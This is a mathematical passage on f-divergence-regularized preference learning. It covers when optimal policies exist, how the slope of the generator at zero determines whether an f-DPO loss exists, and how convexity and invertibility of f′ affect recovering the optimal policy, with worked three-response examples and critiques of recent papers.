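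For forward KL in the three-response case, r_max is 2, q is 0.2 and f′(u) is −1/u, so the interval runs from 2.1 to 2.5. The total is 0.656 at the midpoint, 2.3, and 0.864 at the next midpoint, 2.2, so λ must be below 2.2. At 2.15 the total is 1.056, so λ lies between 2.15 and 2.2. Twenty halvings shrink the original interval to less than a millionth of its length, and the bisection converges to 2.162. The resulting policy is (0.116, 0.267, 0.617).

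Roulet and colleagues use the algorithm to replace softmax, the standard function for turning a network's scores into probabilities, and report negligible computational overhead. On ImageNet, an image classifier they trained with one alpha-divergence reached 77.56% accuracy, compared with 76.87% for the usual KL version and 72.24% for Jensen-Shannon.

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function to define policies in multi-step reinforcement learning problems. The optimal policy has the same form, with the best achievable long-run value of each action in place of its immediate reward. The paper proves that the number of samples needed to train with certain alpha-family divergences grows polynomially with the problem's parameters, while its bound for softmax grows exponentially.

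These uses all involve a list of classes, tokens or actions that a computer can enumerate. Each evaluation of S requires the reward and reference probability of every item on the list. A language model has too many possible complete responses to enumerate, so S is as impossible to compute exactly as the sum in Z(x). Bisection still works on a fixed set of candidate responses, but it finds the normalizing constant only for that set.

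### When the marginal penalty has a ceiling

The upper limit f′(∞) restricts which values of λ are valid. It is infinite for reverse KL and chi-squared, 0 for forward KL, log 2 for Jensen-Shannon, and 1 for squared Hellinger.

When f′(∞) is finite, the marginal penalty on a response can never exceed β f′(∞), however far its probability rises above the reference. If the reward minus λ were at least as large as this ceiling, no finite density ratio could satisfy stationarity. So λ must satisfy

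λ > r_max − β f′(∞)

For forward KL, this means λ must be greater than the highest reward. With finitely many responses, some λ in this range always makes the probabilities sum to one. As λ falls toward the highest reward, the density ratio of the best response grows without bound. Since that response has positive reference probability, the total probability exceeds one before λ reaches the highest reward.

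An infinite set of responses can break this argument. Number the responses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let

π_ref(k) = 2^(−k),  r(k) = 1 − (2/3)^k

The rewards approach 1 but never reach it, so there is no best response. Under forward KL the density ratio is β/(λ − r(k)), and λ must be at least 1. (It can equal 1 here because no reward does.) The total probability is largest at the smallest permitted λ, where it is

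S(1) = Σ 2^(−k) β (3/2)^k = β Σ (3/4)^k = 3β

If β is at least 1/3, some λ makes the total one, and an optimal policy exists. If β is below 1/3, the total is less than one for every permitted λ.

The dual bound shows that no optimal policy exists in that case. For β = 0.2 and λ = 1, the bound on the net reward is 0.6403. Only a policy with density ratios 0.2 × (3/2)^k could reach it, but the resulting probabilities sum to 0.6. Adding the missing 0.4 to response 10 gives a net reward of 0.634, and adding it to response 20 instead gives 0.6402. Moving it to later responses brings the net reward as close to the bound as we like, but no policy reaches it.

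Reverse KL has an optimum in this example for every positive β because Z is finite: it is an average of exp(r/β), and all the rewards are below 1. With the same reference policy but unbounded rewards r(k) = k, Z is infinite when β is 1.44 or less, and the net reward under reverse KL has no upper limit.

Language models have a maximum response length, so their response sets are finite and an optimum exists. But a milder form of the same effect remains. If we keep only the first 20 responses in the example, with β still 0.2, the optimal policy under forward KL gives the last response about 40% of the probability, although the reference policy produces it about once in a million samples. Its density ratio is more than 400,000, compared with about 7 under reverse KL with the same β. The two generators have the same f″(1), so the penalties are equally strong near the reference. Farther away, forward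 KL heavily penalizes dropping a response but does little to prevent a huge increase in the probability of a rare one. This is a weakness if the reward model overestimates some rare responses.

### Minimum penalty coefficients

Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalence of Empirical Risk Minimization to Regularization on the Family of f-Divergences*, already studied how large the penalty coefficient must be for a solution to exist, and their 2026 paper extends the analysis. They choose a probability distribution over models instead of responses, and they minimize a non-negative loss, which corresponds to −r. They write λ for the penalty coefficient β, and β or N(λ) for the normalizing constant λ(x). Their reverse relative entropy is called forward KL here.

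They prove that if their solution exists for one penalty coefficient, it exists for every larger one. The permitted values therefore form an interval, which may begin above zero. In one of the 2024 examples, a model has a single parameter θ ≥ 0, its loss is θ², and the reference density is 4θ² exp(−2θ). Under forward KL, the largest possible total probability is

β ∫ 4 exp(−2θ) dθ = 2β

so the minimum β is 1/2. When the loss is (θ − 1)² instead, the corresponding integral is infinite and every positive β works. The reference density is zero at the best parameter in the first example, but positive there in the second. In general, the minimum β for forward KL is one divided by the reference average of 1/(r_sup − r), where r_sup is the least upper bound on the rewards. This gives 1/2 for the first example and 1/3 for the numbered responses above.

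Both papers list squared Hellinger among the divergences with no positive minimum β, which is wrong in general. The inverse of its derivative is 1/(1 − s)², which is positive on both sides of s = 1, but only values of s below 1 are possible because f′(u) = 1 − 1/√u never reaches 1. If we change the rewards of the numbered responses to 1 − (4/5)^k, the total probability under squared Hellinger is at most 25β²/7. This is less than 1 when β is below about 0.53, so there is no optimum.

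The papers also say that chi-squared can have a minimum, but for a different reason. Their theorem requires every density ratio to be positive. In the three-response case, chi-squared meets this requirement only when β is above 0.44. Below that value, an optimum still exists but gives the first response zero probability. The 2026 paper describes existence as an open problem when its conditions fail, but Latham and Moharrami's result settles the question for strictly convex, differentiable generators and finitely many responses.

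The two papers also appear to contradict each other. The 2024 paper says the normalizing constant λ(x) rises with the penalty coefficient β, while the 2026 paper says that, under an extra condition on f, it falls. For forward KL both are right, because they use different generators. With −log u, λ(x) equals the optimal policy's expected reward plus β, and this sum rises with β. The 2026 paper adds u − 1 to the generator, which removes the β term and leaves only the expected reward, and this falls as β increases. But for reverse KL, λ(x) falls with either common generator, so the 2024 claim doesn't hold for every f.

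### Changing the divergence by changing the reward

In their 2026 paper, Daunas and colleagues prove that any interior solution under one divergence is also the solution under another, provided we transform the reward. Suppose a policy is optimal for the reward r and generator f, and all its density ratios are positive. For a second generator g, the same policy satisfies stationarity if the reward is β g′(u) plus a constant. Substituting the formula for u gives

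r̃(y) = β g′( (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β ) ) + c

In the three-response case, the forward KL optimum is (0.116, 0.267, 0.617) for the rewards (0, 1.6, 2). Reverse KL with the same β gives this policy when the rewards are (0, 0.67, 1.30).

The choice of divergence still matters. The transformation contains λ(x), so it changes from prompt to prompt, and we can't write it down until we have solved the problem. More importantly, preference data give meaning to the size of a reward difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the original rewards imply an 83% probability that an annotator will choose the second response over the first, while the transformed rewards imply 66%. If the data show 83%, only the original rewards fit, and the two divergences then lead to different policies.

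### Using the formula to learn online

Wu and colleagues use the formula to analyze an algorithm that collects preferences as it learns. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, collects a preference between them, and refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. It then adds a bonus to uncertain reward estimates and switches to the optimal policy for the adjusted rewards.

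The analysis depends on how much net reward we lose by using the optimal policy for a slightly wrong reward. Changing one estimated reward changes both the policy and λ(x). Since the changes in the probabilities must sum to zero, λ(x) drops out of the derivative of the net reward. The remaining terms are multiplied by the error in the reward, so the derivative is zero when the estimate is correct. The loss therefore grows with the square of the error. If the error after t rounds shrinks like 1/√t, the loss in that round is about 1/t, and the total loss over T rounds is about log T.

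This is the first logarithmic bound on cumulative loss, or regret, for online learning from preferences with general f-divergences. It assumes that a finite set of candidate reward functions includes the true one and that the algorithm can compute the optimal policy in every round. The bound also includes a measure of the reward functions' complexity, which for linear rewards can itself grow like log T over T rounds. A second algorithm uses the derivative of f to decide what to sample, without computing the bonus, and ends within about 1/T of the best net reward.

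The choice of f affects the bound through a constant, the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)) over the policies that the candidate rewards can produce. For reverse KL, this constant is always 1. For forward KL, f″(u) is 1/u², so the constant is the largest density ratio. In the example with 20 responses, that ratio was more than 400,000, so a bound that grows only logarithmically with T would be nearly uninformative until T was enormous.

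## How the slope of f at zero decides whether a loss exists

If we solve the stationarity condition for the reward instead of the policy, we get

r(x, y) = β f′(u) + λ(x) − ν(y)

The difference in reward between the two responses in a preference pair is then

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) − ν(y_w) + ν(y_l)

The normalizing constant λ(x) cancels, as β log Z(x) did under reverse KL, but the non-negativity multipliers remain because each response has its own. We can compute the f′ terms from the two models' probabilities for the pair, but not ν(y_w) or ν(y_l). We can therefore get a DPO-style loss only if the multipliers are zero, which depends on the slope of f as u approaches zero.

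### What a positive multiplier hides

Complementary slackness makes ν(y) zero for every response with positive probability, so the problem comes only from responses that the optimal policy drops. For an example, take the generator

f(u) = (4/3) u^(3/2) − 2u + 2/3,  f′(u) = 2√u − 2

The function f is strictly convex and f″(1) = 1, so near the reference policy it penalizes deviation as strongly as reverse KL does. Its slope at zero is −2. In the three-response case, with rewards (0, 1.6, 2) and β = 0.5, the normalizing constant is 1.359 and the optimal policy is (0, 0.462, 0.538).

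The density ratios still give the correct reward gap between the second and third responses. Their values of β f′(u) are 0.241 and 0.641, which differ by 0.4, as their rewards do. For the first response, β f′(0) is −1, so the density ratios give a gap of 1.24 between the second and first responses, although their rewards differ by 1.6. The remaining 0.36 is ν for the first response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the second response over the first 83% of the time, but the probability computed from the density ratios is 78%.

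No other formula based on the density ratios could fix this, because many different rewards lead to the same optimal policy, so we can't recover the reward from the policy. The first response gets no probability until its reward rises above 0.359. Lowering its reward from 0 to −5 therefore doesn't change the optimal policy, but it raises the chance that an annotator prefers the second response from 83% to more than 99%. The multiplier ν(y) is how far a dropped response's reward falls below the level at which the policy would start to use it.

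### The theorem of 2023

Wang and colleagues gave a condition under which the multipliers vanish. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- π_ref gives every response positive probability.
- f′ is invertible.
- Zero is not in the domain of f′.

The theorem concludes that the reward equals β f′(u) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the response. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the f-DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

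−log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) )

Under reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1. The ones cancel and the ordinary DPO loss remains.

The first assumption ensures that the density ratio exists, and language models satisfy it because a softmax never returns exactly zero. The second lets Wang and colleagues write the policy as a function of the reward. The third removes ν(y). The stationarity condition contains f′(u) for every response, so if f′ is undefined at zero, no response can satisfy the condition with u = 0. Every probability must then be positive, so complementary slackness makes every ν(y) zero. The reward is then β f′(u) + λ(x), and λ(x) cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

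By this test, both KL divergences and Jensen-Shannon pass, while chi-squared and total variation fail.

### Why the limit matters and the domain does not

Whether zero is in the domain of f′ can be a matter of convention. If we define f only on the positive numbers, zero is never in the domain of f′, even for chi-squared. Nor does it help to ask whether we can evaluate the formula for f′ at zero. Consider a generator with derivative

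f′(u) = exp(−1/u)

The formula is undefined at u = 0. The derivative rises strictly from 0 toward 1, so it is invertible, and the generator meets all three assumptions as worded. But its optimal policy can still drop responses. Because the marginal penalty has a ceiling of β, λ must exceed the highest reward minus β, which is 1.5 in the three-response case. The slope at zero is 0, so the policy drops every response whose reward is at or below λ. The first response has a reward of 0, so it gets no probability, and the optimal policy is about (0, 0.06, 0.94).

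The proof has a gap in its use of stationarity. The stationarity condition doesn't apply where f has no derivative, so it can't rule out a policy with a density ratio of zero. To rule one out, we have to show that some other policy has a higher net reward, and whether one does depends on the slope of f close to zero.

In *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yang and Zhang (2019) already stated the condition as a limit, though they also treated the wording about the domain as equivalent. They studied reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy. If the derivative of the bonus tends to infinity as an action's probability falls to zero, the optimal policy gives every action positive probability. The infinity is positive because they add a concave bonus, whereas we subtract a convex penalty.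 Shannon entropy has this property. Tsallis entropy, a family with a parameter q, has it when q is between 0 and 1 but not when q is above 1.

Li and colleagues point out that a softmax policy gives some probability to terrible actions, which may be unsafe. They looked for bonuses that remove such actions while keeping several good ones, whereas preference learning needs every response to keep some probability. They also prove that a positively weighted sum of two bonuses has a finite slope at zero only if both bonuses do. One infinite slope is therefore enough to keep every response in use, which is why Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, could make chi-squared do this by adding some reverse KL.

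A finite slope makes dropped responses possible, but they don't occur in every problem. Li and colleagues show that with a finite slope, a small enough coefficient on the bonus leaves one action in each state, and a large enough one keeps them all. The same is true of the penalty coefficient here. With the generator 2√u − 2 as its derivative, the first response in the example keeps some probability whenever β is above 0.626, and the f-DPO formula then gives all the reward gaps correctly. In general, no response drops out if

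r_max − r_min < β ( f′(1) − f′(0) )

where r_min is the lowest reward. This inequality follows from the upper bound on λ in the previous section. It is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing the range of the rewards over all possible responses, and the reward is what we are trying to learn. We would rather have a generator that works for any reward and any β.

### The exact condition

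Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found exactly which generators do. They call f "DPO-inducing" if substituting any optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model yields the f-DPO loss. Suppose f is continuous, has a continuous derivative on the positive numbers, and f′(u) has a limit as u falls to zero. Then f is DPO-inducing if and only if

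lim f′(u) = −∞ as u → 0

If f is convex, f′ never decreases, so the limit always exists. For every convex generator with a continuous derivative, the result therefore determines whether a loss exists. It does not cover total variation, because that generator has a corner at u = 1.

Pipano and colleagues first turn the question about the loss into one about the policy. They call f "interior-inducing" if, for every reward, every reference policy with no zeros and every positive β, all optimal policies are interior solutions. They then prove that f is interior-inducing if and only if it is DPO-inducing.

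Interior solutions give the loss because, as in the previous section, the reward minus the marginal penalty is the same for every response that the optimal policy uses. For a preference pair, this means

r(x, y_w) − β f′(u_w) = r(x, y_l) − β f′(u_l)

Rearranging this gives the reward gap in the f-DPO loss. In this step we only have to evaluate f′ at two density ratios, so f doesn't have to be convex and f′ doesn't have to be invertible.

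Conversely, suppose that for some reward an optimal policy gives zero probability to a response in the preference data. Pipano and colleagues say only that we then can't express the reward gap through the policy. The example above shows why when f is convex and has a finite slope at zero. We can lower that response's reward further without changing the policy.

### Moving a little probability to a dropped response

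It remains to connect interior solutions with the slope. Suppose a policy gives response i zero probability and response j positive probability, and move a small amount ε from j to i. Write t = ε/π_ref(i) for the new density ratio of response i. For small ε, the change in net reward per unit of probability moved is approximately

r(i) − r(j) + β f′(u_j) − β ( f(t) − f(0) )/t

The first two terms are the change in expected reward, and the third is the reduction in penalty from using response j less. None of these depends on ε. The fraction in the last term is the average slope of f between 0 and t. If the slope tends to −∞ at zero, so does this average, and the last term grows without limit as ε shrinks. For small enough ε it outweighs the other terms, however low the reward of response i is, so the original policy can't be optimal.

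For example, under reverse KL with β = 0.5, always choosing the third response gives a net reward of 1.195. Moving 1% of the probability to the first response, which has the lowest reward, reduces the expected reward by 0.02 but reduces the penalty by 0.033, so the net reward rises to 1.208.

For the generator with a slope of −2 at zero, however, the average slope is never below −2, so the last term can't exceed 1. At that generator's optimal policy, (0, 0.462, 0.538), moving probability from the third response to the first changes the net reward at a rate of −2 + 0.641 + 1 = −0.359. This rate is −ν for the first response, so the multiplier ν is also the rate at which net reward falls when we start using a dropped response.

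If f(0) is infinite, as it is for forward KL, a policy that drops any response has an infinite penalty, so it can't be optimal.

Huang and colleagues describe the 2023 condition as a barrier that forces the optimal policy to give every response positive probability. The barrier works if it is infinitely steep where a response's probability reaches zero, even if its height is finite. Under reverse KL, for example, f(0) is 0, and a policy can drop two of the three responses for a penalty of only 0.80.

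### Rewards that empty every response but one

For the converse, Pipano and colleagues assume that f(0) is finite and that the average slope of f between 0 and t stays above some fixed number as t shrinks toward 0. They then construct a problem in which the optimal policy gives zero probability to every response except one.

The reference policy gives each of n responses probability 1/n. Let m be a lower bound on the average slope of f between 0 and t for all positive t up to n, and let D be the largest value of f′ between 1 and 2n. The first response has reward max(1, β(D − m) + 1), and the others have reward 0.

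Consider any policy that doesn't put all its probability on the first response. If the first response has a probability below 1/n, some other response has one above 1/n. Swapping the two probabilities raises the expected reward and leaves the penalty the same, because the reference policy is uniform. If the first response already has at least 1/n, choose another response that has some probability and move all of it to the first. Three things change, measured per unit of probability moved:

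- The expected reward rises by the first response's reward.
- The penalty from the first response rises by at most βD.
- The penalty from the emptied response rises by at most −βm.

The net gain is at least the first response's reward minus βD plus βm, and this bound is at least 1. We can therefore improve every policy except the one that always chooses the first response, which makes that policy the only optimum.

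With three equally likely responses, β = 0.5 and the generator whose slope at zero is −2, m is −2 and D is 2.90, so the first response's reward in the construction is 3.45. This is more than necessary. For a convex generator, the KKT conditions show that a response with reference probability q takes all the probability once its reward exceeds every other reward by at least

β ( f′(1/q) − f′(0) )

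The threshold is 1.73 in the example. Rewards of 2 and 4 for the first response both exceed it, so they lead to the same policy, although annotators would prefer that response to either of the others 88% of the time at a reward of 2 and 98% at a reward of 4. If the slope at zero is −∞, the threshold is infinite and no finite reward can reduce the other responses' probabilities to zero.

Classification has a similar threshold. A loss has a separation margin if it is zero once the correct class's score exceeds all the others by a fixed amount, which is 1 for the hinge loss used in support vector machines. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) links the existence of a margin to whether the matching prediction function can give some classes zero probability. A margin is useful in classification because training can ignore examples that the classifier already gets right by that amount. In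 preference learning, the same flat region makes it impossible to tell from the loss how large the reward gap is.

A finite slope at zero also limits the preferences the f-DPO loss can express if we use it anyway. If f′(0) = −2 and β = 0.5, β f′(u) can't fall below −1, and it is 0 for a response at its reference probability. If training leaves the preferred response at its reference probability and lowers the probability of the other response, the implied reward gap can't exceed 1. The predicted preference probability then can't exceed 73%, even if every annotator prefers that response.

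### Generators whose slope has no limit

Pipano and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't require f′ to have a limit at zero. It has two cases:

- If f(0) is infinite, f is DPO-inducing.
- If f(0) is finite, f is DPO-inducing if and only if (f(t) − f(0))/t takes values below any given number at points arbitrarily close to zero.

The second case uses the average slope because that is what matters when we move a small amount of probability to a dropped response. The slope at a single point can be misleading. For f(t) = t² sin(1/t²), the derivative swings between huge positive and huge negative values near zero, but the average slope is t sin(1/t²), which tends to zero. This generator fails. For f(t) = √t sin(1/t), the average slope is sin(1/t)/√t, which also swings back and forth but reaches lower and lower values as t shrinks. This one passes, because we only need some small ε for which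 the move raises the net reward. (To make f(1) zero, we subtract a multiple of t from each function, which shifts the average slope by a constant and doesn't affect either result.)

The sign of an infinite slope also matters. The generator √u − u fails the test because its slope at zero is +∞, which means the penalty rises at an unlimited rate as the policy starts to use a dropped response.

None of these three functions is convex, and most users of f-divergences will never need the general version. However, it shows that if f is smooth away from zero, only its behavior at zero determines whether the loss exists.

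### What the newer result no longer assumes

The 2023 theorem requires f′ to be invertible, and its setting requires f to be convex, but the 2026 result requires neither. For example, f(u) = ½(log u)² has the derivative (log u)/u, which rises until u = e and then falls back toward zero. This means f is not convex everywhere and f′ is not invertible. The slope of f at zero is still −∞, so the f-DPO loss follows from every optimal policy. Pipano and colleagues chose this generator for their training method because they expected it to reduce probability displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair.

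They prove their result for a finite number of responses. The argument for moving probability to a dropped response compares only two responses at a time, so it also works for an infinite list if an optimal policy exists. The previous section gave a case under forward KL where no optimal policy exists even though the slope is −∞.

Daunas and colleagues work with general sets, including continuous ones, and prove that their solution gives positive probability to exactly the same outcomes as the reference distribution. They describe this as a bias that no choice of f-divergence can overcome. But the proof assumes that every density ratio is positive. This assumption always holds when the slope of f at zero is −∞, but when the slope is finite, it excludes problems in which the optimal policy drops some of the reference distribution's outcomes.

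If f′ is not invertible, different probability ratios can imply the same reward. With f(u) = ½(log u)², for example, f′ has the same value at u = 2 and u = 4, so a response that training has made twice as likely gets the same implied reward as one it has made four times as likely.

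## What the invertibility of f' is needed for

Wang and colleagues assume that f′ is invertible and Pipano and colleagues do not, but both arrive at the same loss because deriving it from an optimal policy never uses the inverse of f′. Computing a policy from a reward does require the inverse. Invertibility also matters after training, for determining whether the policy that minimizes the loss is the one that maximizes the penalized reward.

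### Where the inverse appears

To compute the optimal policy for a known reward, we solve the stationarity condition for the density ratio, which gives u = (f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β). Wu and colleagues do this in every round of their online algorithms, so those algorithms require f′ to be invertible. One of them also uses the slope of the inverse, 1/f″(u), which measures how strongly an error in a response's estimated reward affects its density ratio. The algorithm samples a response with probability proportional to π_ref/f″(u), so it collects more data where errors have a larger effect. Under reverse KL, 1/f″(u) is u, and the rule reduces to sampling from the current policy. Under forward KL it is u², so the rule favors responses that the policy has already made more likely. At the forward KL optimum in the three-response case, (0.116, 0.267, 0.617), it would choose the third response 88% of the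 time. Wu and colleagues mix this rule with two others that favor high and low estimated rewards, in case a bad early estimate makes the slope nearly zero for a response worth sampling.

Deriving the loss, by contrast, requires only the stationarity condition, so we could remove every inverse from the proof by Wang and colleagues and still obtain the loss.

Training produces a policy that minimizes the loss, or comes close, but neither paper proves that this policy is optimal for the reward behind the preferences. Both papers instead start from an optimal policy, which leaves open whether other policies minimize the same loss.

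### What the assumption rules out

If f is convex and differentiable, f′ is one-to-one exactly when f is strictly convex. In defining f-divergences, Wang and colleagues require f to be strictly convex only around u = 1. Their assumption that f′ is invertible extends this requirement to every density ratio.

Assuming that f′ is invertible also rules out every non-convex generator that passes the slope test of Pipano and colleagues. A continuous, invertible function is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. The test requires f′ to start at −∞, so f′ must be increasing, which makes f strictly convex. Their paper appears to drop two assumptions, convexity and invertibility, but for generators that pass the test, dropping convexity requires dropping invertibility too.

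f′ can fail to have an inverse because it jumps, is constant on an interval, or switches between increasing and decreasing, and each of these causes a different problem.

### A jump: many rewards give one policy

Add some total variation to reverse KL:

f(u) = u log u + half the absolute value of u − 1

This generator's derivative is log u + 1/2 below u = 1 and log u + 3/2 above it. The generator is strictly convex and its slope at zero is −∞, so there is exactly one optimal policy, and it gives every response positive probability. The derivative never takes the same value twice, but it skips the values from 1/2 to 3/2, so its inverse is undefined there.

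If we set the inverse to 1 in the gap, the formula for the policy works. A response then keeps its reference probability whenever (r − λ)/β lies between 1/2 and 3/2. With β = 0.5, the whole policy equals the reference if the highest and lowest rewards differ by at most 0.5.

However, the reward can't be recovered from the policy. If a prompt has two responses, every reward gap between 0 and 0.5 leads to the same policy, although the chance that an annotator chooses the better response ranges from 50% to 62%. The f-DPO loss can't represent preferences between these two values, such as 55% of annotators preferring the first response. The implied reward gap is zero at the reference policy and more than 0.5 at any other policy, because one response can rise above its reference probability only if the other falls below.

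The stationarity condition gives an exact reward only where f has a derivative, so a jump in f' breaks the derivation of the loss, even though f is strictly convex and the optimal policy is unique. Total variation by itself has the same jump, and its derivative is also constant on each side, so f' is not one-to-one.

### A flat stretch: many policies fit one reward

Now take a generator whose derivative follows reverse KL up to u = 2, stays constant from 2 to 4, and then rises again:

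- f′(u) = log u + 1 for u up to 2
- f′(u) = log 2 + 1 for u from 2 to 4
- f′(u) = log(u/2) + 1 for u above 4

This f is convex and has a continuous derivative, but it is a straight line between 2 and 4. Suppose the reference probabilities are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the rewards are (0.69, 0.69, 0) and β = 0.5. The third response's optimal probability is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the other two. We can divide this 0.6 in any way that gives each of them between 0.2 and 0.4. The expected reward doesn't change because their rewards are equal, and the penalty doesn't change because the ratios of their probabilities to the reference probabilities stay between 2 and 4, where f is straight. So (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) are all optimal.

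These policies also have the same f-DPO loss, since they imply the same rewards. We therefore can't use the loss to choose between them, but they all achieve the same objective value. However, a tiny error in the estimated reward can halve or double a response's probability. If the first response's reward is slightly higher than the second's, the optimal policy is close to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and if it is slightly lower, the optimal policy is close to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

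Even an invertible f′ can give nearly equal implied rewards to very different values of u, the ratio of policy to reference probability. Under forward KL, f′(u) is −0.01 at u = 100 and −0.001 at u = 1,000. With β = 1, the implied rewards differ by 0.009, which changes a predicted preference by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Reducing the sampling error to that size would take about 50,000 comparisons. With forward KL, ordinary amounts of preference data therefore do little to determine how far to raise a response that is already far above its reference probability. Under reverse KL, whose f′ is also invertible, the implied rewards at the same two ratios differ by 2.3.

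### From the minimizer back to the optimal policy

For a strictly convex f, we can prove the converse that both papers leave out. Assume that f has a continuous derivative for u > 0, with f'(u) → −∞ as u → 0⁺. Assume also that there are finitely many responses and that π_ref gives each one positive probability. Then rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, correspond one to one with policies that give every response positive probability.

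One half of the proof is short. Every reward has exactly one optimal policy, which is interior and stays the same when we add a constant to the reward. If two rewards have the same optimal policy, then by stationarity each equals β f′(u) plus its own constant, so they differ only by a constant.

It remains to show that every such policy is optimal for some reward. Take any policy π with density ratios u, all positive, and define the reward

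r(y) = β f′(u(y))

Let v be the density ratios of any other policy. A convex function lies on or above its tangent lines, so

f(v) ≥ f(u) + f′(u)(v − u)

Multiply by β, replace β f′(u) with r, and average over the responses under π_ref:

Σ π_ref(y) [ r(y) v(y) − β f(v(y)) ] ≤ Σ π_ref(y) [ r(y) u(y) − β f(u(y)) ]

The left side is the other policy's net reward and the right side is π's, so π is optimal. Since f is strictly convex, the two sides are equal only if v = u for every response, so no other policy is optimal.

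For example, with the reference probabilities from the three-response case, the policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has density ratios of 0.4, 1 and 2.5. With β = 0.5, it is optimal for rewards of (−0.46, 0, 0.46) under reverse KL and (−0.75, 0, 0.30) under forward KL. The result of Rafailov and colleagues for reverse KL also carries over. Among all the shifted versions of a reward, only the one with λ = 0 has the form β f′(u).

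Suppose that the preference data follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward r and that the comparisons connect all the responses. For each pair, the average loss is smallest when the predicted preference equals the true one. The optimal policy achieves this for every pair, so every minimizer must do the same. A minimizer's values of β f′(u) therefore match r up to a constant, and the tangent-line argument shows that the minimizer is the optimal policy for r.

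This argument assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that the data contain enough labels to show the true preference probabilities. If every annotator agrees on a pair, no finite reward gap fits the data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the loss on such a pair can then approach its minimum regardless of π_ref, because for any fixed probability of the preferred response, it is enough to push the other response's probability toward zero. This is possible because f has infinite slope at zero, the same property that lets us derive the loss.

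Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's observed behavior, uses a similar correspondence. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first studies experts who maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, then extends its result to any strongly convex, differentiable function of the policy. Changing this function changes the recovered reward but not the condition for recovering it. The result doesn't cover an expert who always takes the best action, because this behavior shows which action is best but not by how much.

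### A derivative that rises and then falls

Pipano and colleagues train with the non-convex generator from the previous section:

f(u) = ½ (log u)²,  f′(u) = (log u)/u

The penalty is never negative and is zero only at the reference policy, and f″(1) = 1, as for reverse KL. The derivative peaks at 1/e, about 0.37. They call the resulting loss SquaredPO:

−log σ( (β/u_w) log u_w − (β/u_l) log u_l )

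They describe it as DPO with an adaptive penalty coefficient, β/u instead of β. If the preferred response becomes less likely during training, its coefficient rises, and they expect this to counteract the decline.

The peak limits how much making the preferred response more likely can reduce the loss. With β = 0.01, as in the experiments, raising a response above its reference probability can increase its implied reward by at most 0.0037. Predicting that annotators choose one response 88% of the time requires an implied reward gap of 2. Nearly all of that gap has to come from the other response, whose probability must fall to about 2% of its reference value. DPO with the same β would need the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 200.

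#### One reward gap, three solutions

The tangent-line argument fails for this generator, because f bends downward beyond u = e and no longer stays above its tangents. The following two-response calculation, which is not from their paper, shows the consequences. Let π_ref = (0.01, 0.99) and β = 1, and let the rewards be 0.36 and 0, so that annotators choose the first response 59% of the time. Write p for the probability that the policy gives the first response. A policy satisfies stationarity if

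f′(p/0.01) − f′((1 − p)/0.99) = 0.36

This equation has three solutions:

| p | u₁ | u₂ | f′(u₁) | f′(u₂) | Expected reward | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 2.04 | 0.990 | 0.349 | −0.011 | 0.0073 | 0.0026 | 0.0047 |
| 0.054 | 5.39 | 0.956 | 0.313 | −0.047 | 0.0194 | 0.0152 | 0.0042 |
| 0.152 | 15.23 | 0.856 | 0.179 | −0.181 | 0.0548 | 0.0490 | 0.0058 |

All three policies predict a 59% preference for the first response, so they all minimize the f-DPO loss, and more data would not distinguish them. But only the policy with p = 0.152 maximizes the objective. The policy with p = 0.020 is a local maximum, and the one with p = 0.054 is a local minimum.

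Gradient descent with small steps, starting from the reference policy, stops at p = 0.020. Both of that policy's density ratios are below e, where f is convex, so the policy passes a local test of optimality. We have to compare it with policies much farther from the reference to find out that it isn't the global optimum.

There is also a range of policies that no reward makes optimal. As the reward gap increases, the optimal p rises slowly to about 0.019, then jumps to 0.141 at a gap of about 0.3515, where both values are optimal. The values in between are never optimal, yet each minimizes the loss for some preference probability. This can't happen with a strictly convex f, because the optimal policy then changes continuously with the reward. Daunas and colleagues prove a similar result for the penalty coefficient β. Under their conditions, the normalizing constant is unique and varies continuously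 with β.

The discrepancy grows as the better response becomes rarer. Suppose its reference probability is one in a million, with the same rewards and β. The optimal policy under this generator gives it a probability of about 24%, because ½(log u)² grows much more slowly than u, so raising the probability of a very rare response adds almost nothing to the penalty. Reverse KL would raise its probability to only 1.4 in a million. Training SquaredPO from the reference would stop at about 2.2 in a million, which is close to the reverse KL answer and far from the optimum of its own objective. If the reward model overrates rare responses, that may be the better outcome. SquaredPO resists over-optimization in the experiments of Pipano and colleagues, but this example suggests that finding the optimal policy isn't the reason.

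Pipano and colleagues describe their condition as the one under which the reward-maximization problem remains tractable. That description is too strong for non-convex generators, since we can write down the loss and minimize it without solving the original problem. Elsewhere, they again assume a convex f and an invertible f′ to find all the optimal policies of a related problem, because the KKT conditions then identify exactly those policies.

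### Requirements for each direction

The table lists what f must satisfy for each derivation to work for every reward and every β, assuming there are finitely many responses and the reference policy gives each one positive probability.

| Derivation | Continuous f′ for u > 0 | Slope of −∞ at zero | Convex f | One-to-one f′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy from a reward, using (f′)⁻¹ | yes | no | yes | yes |
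| f-DPO loss from an optimal policy | yes | yes | no | no |
| An optimal policy from a minimizer of the loss | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The only optimal policy from a minimizer of the loss | yes | yes | yes | yes |

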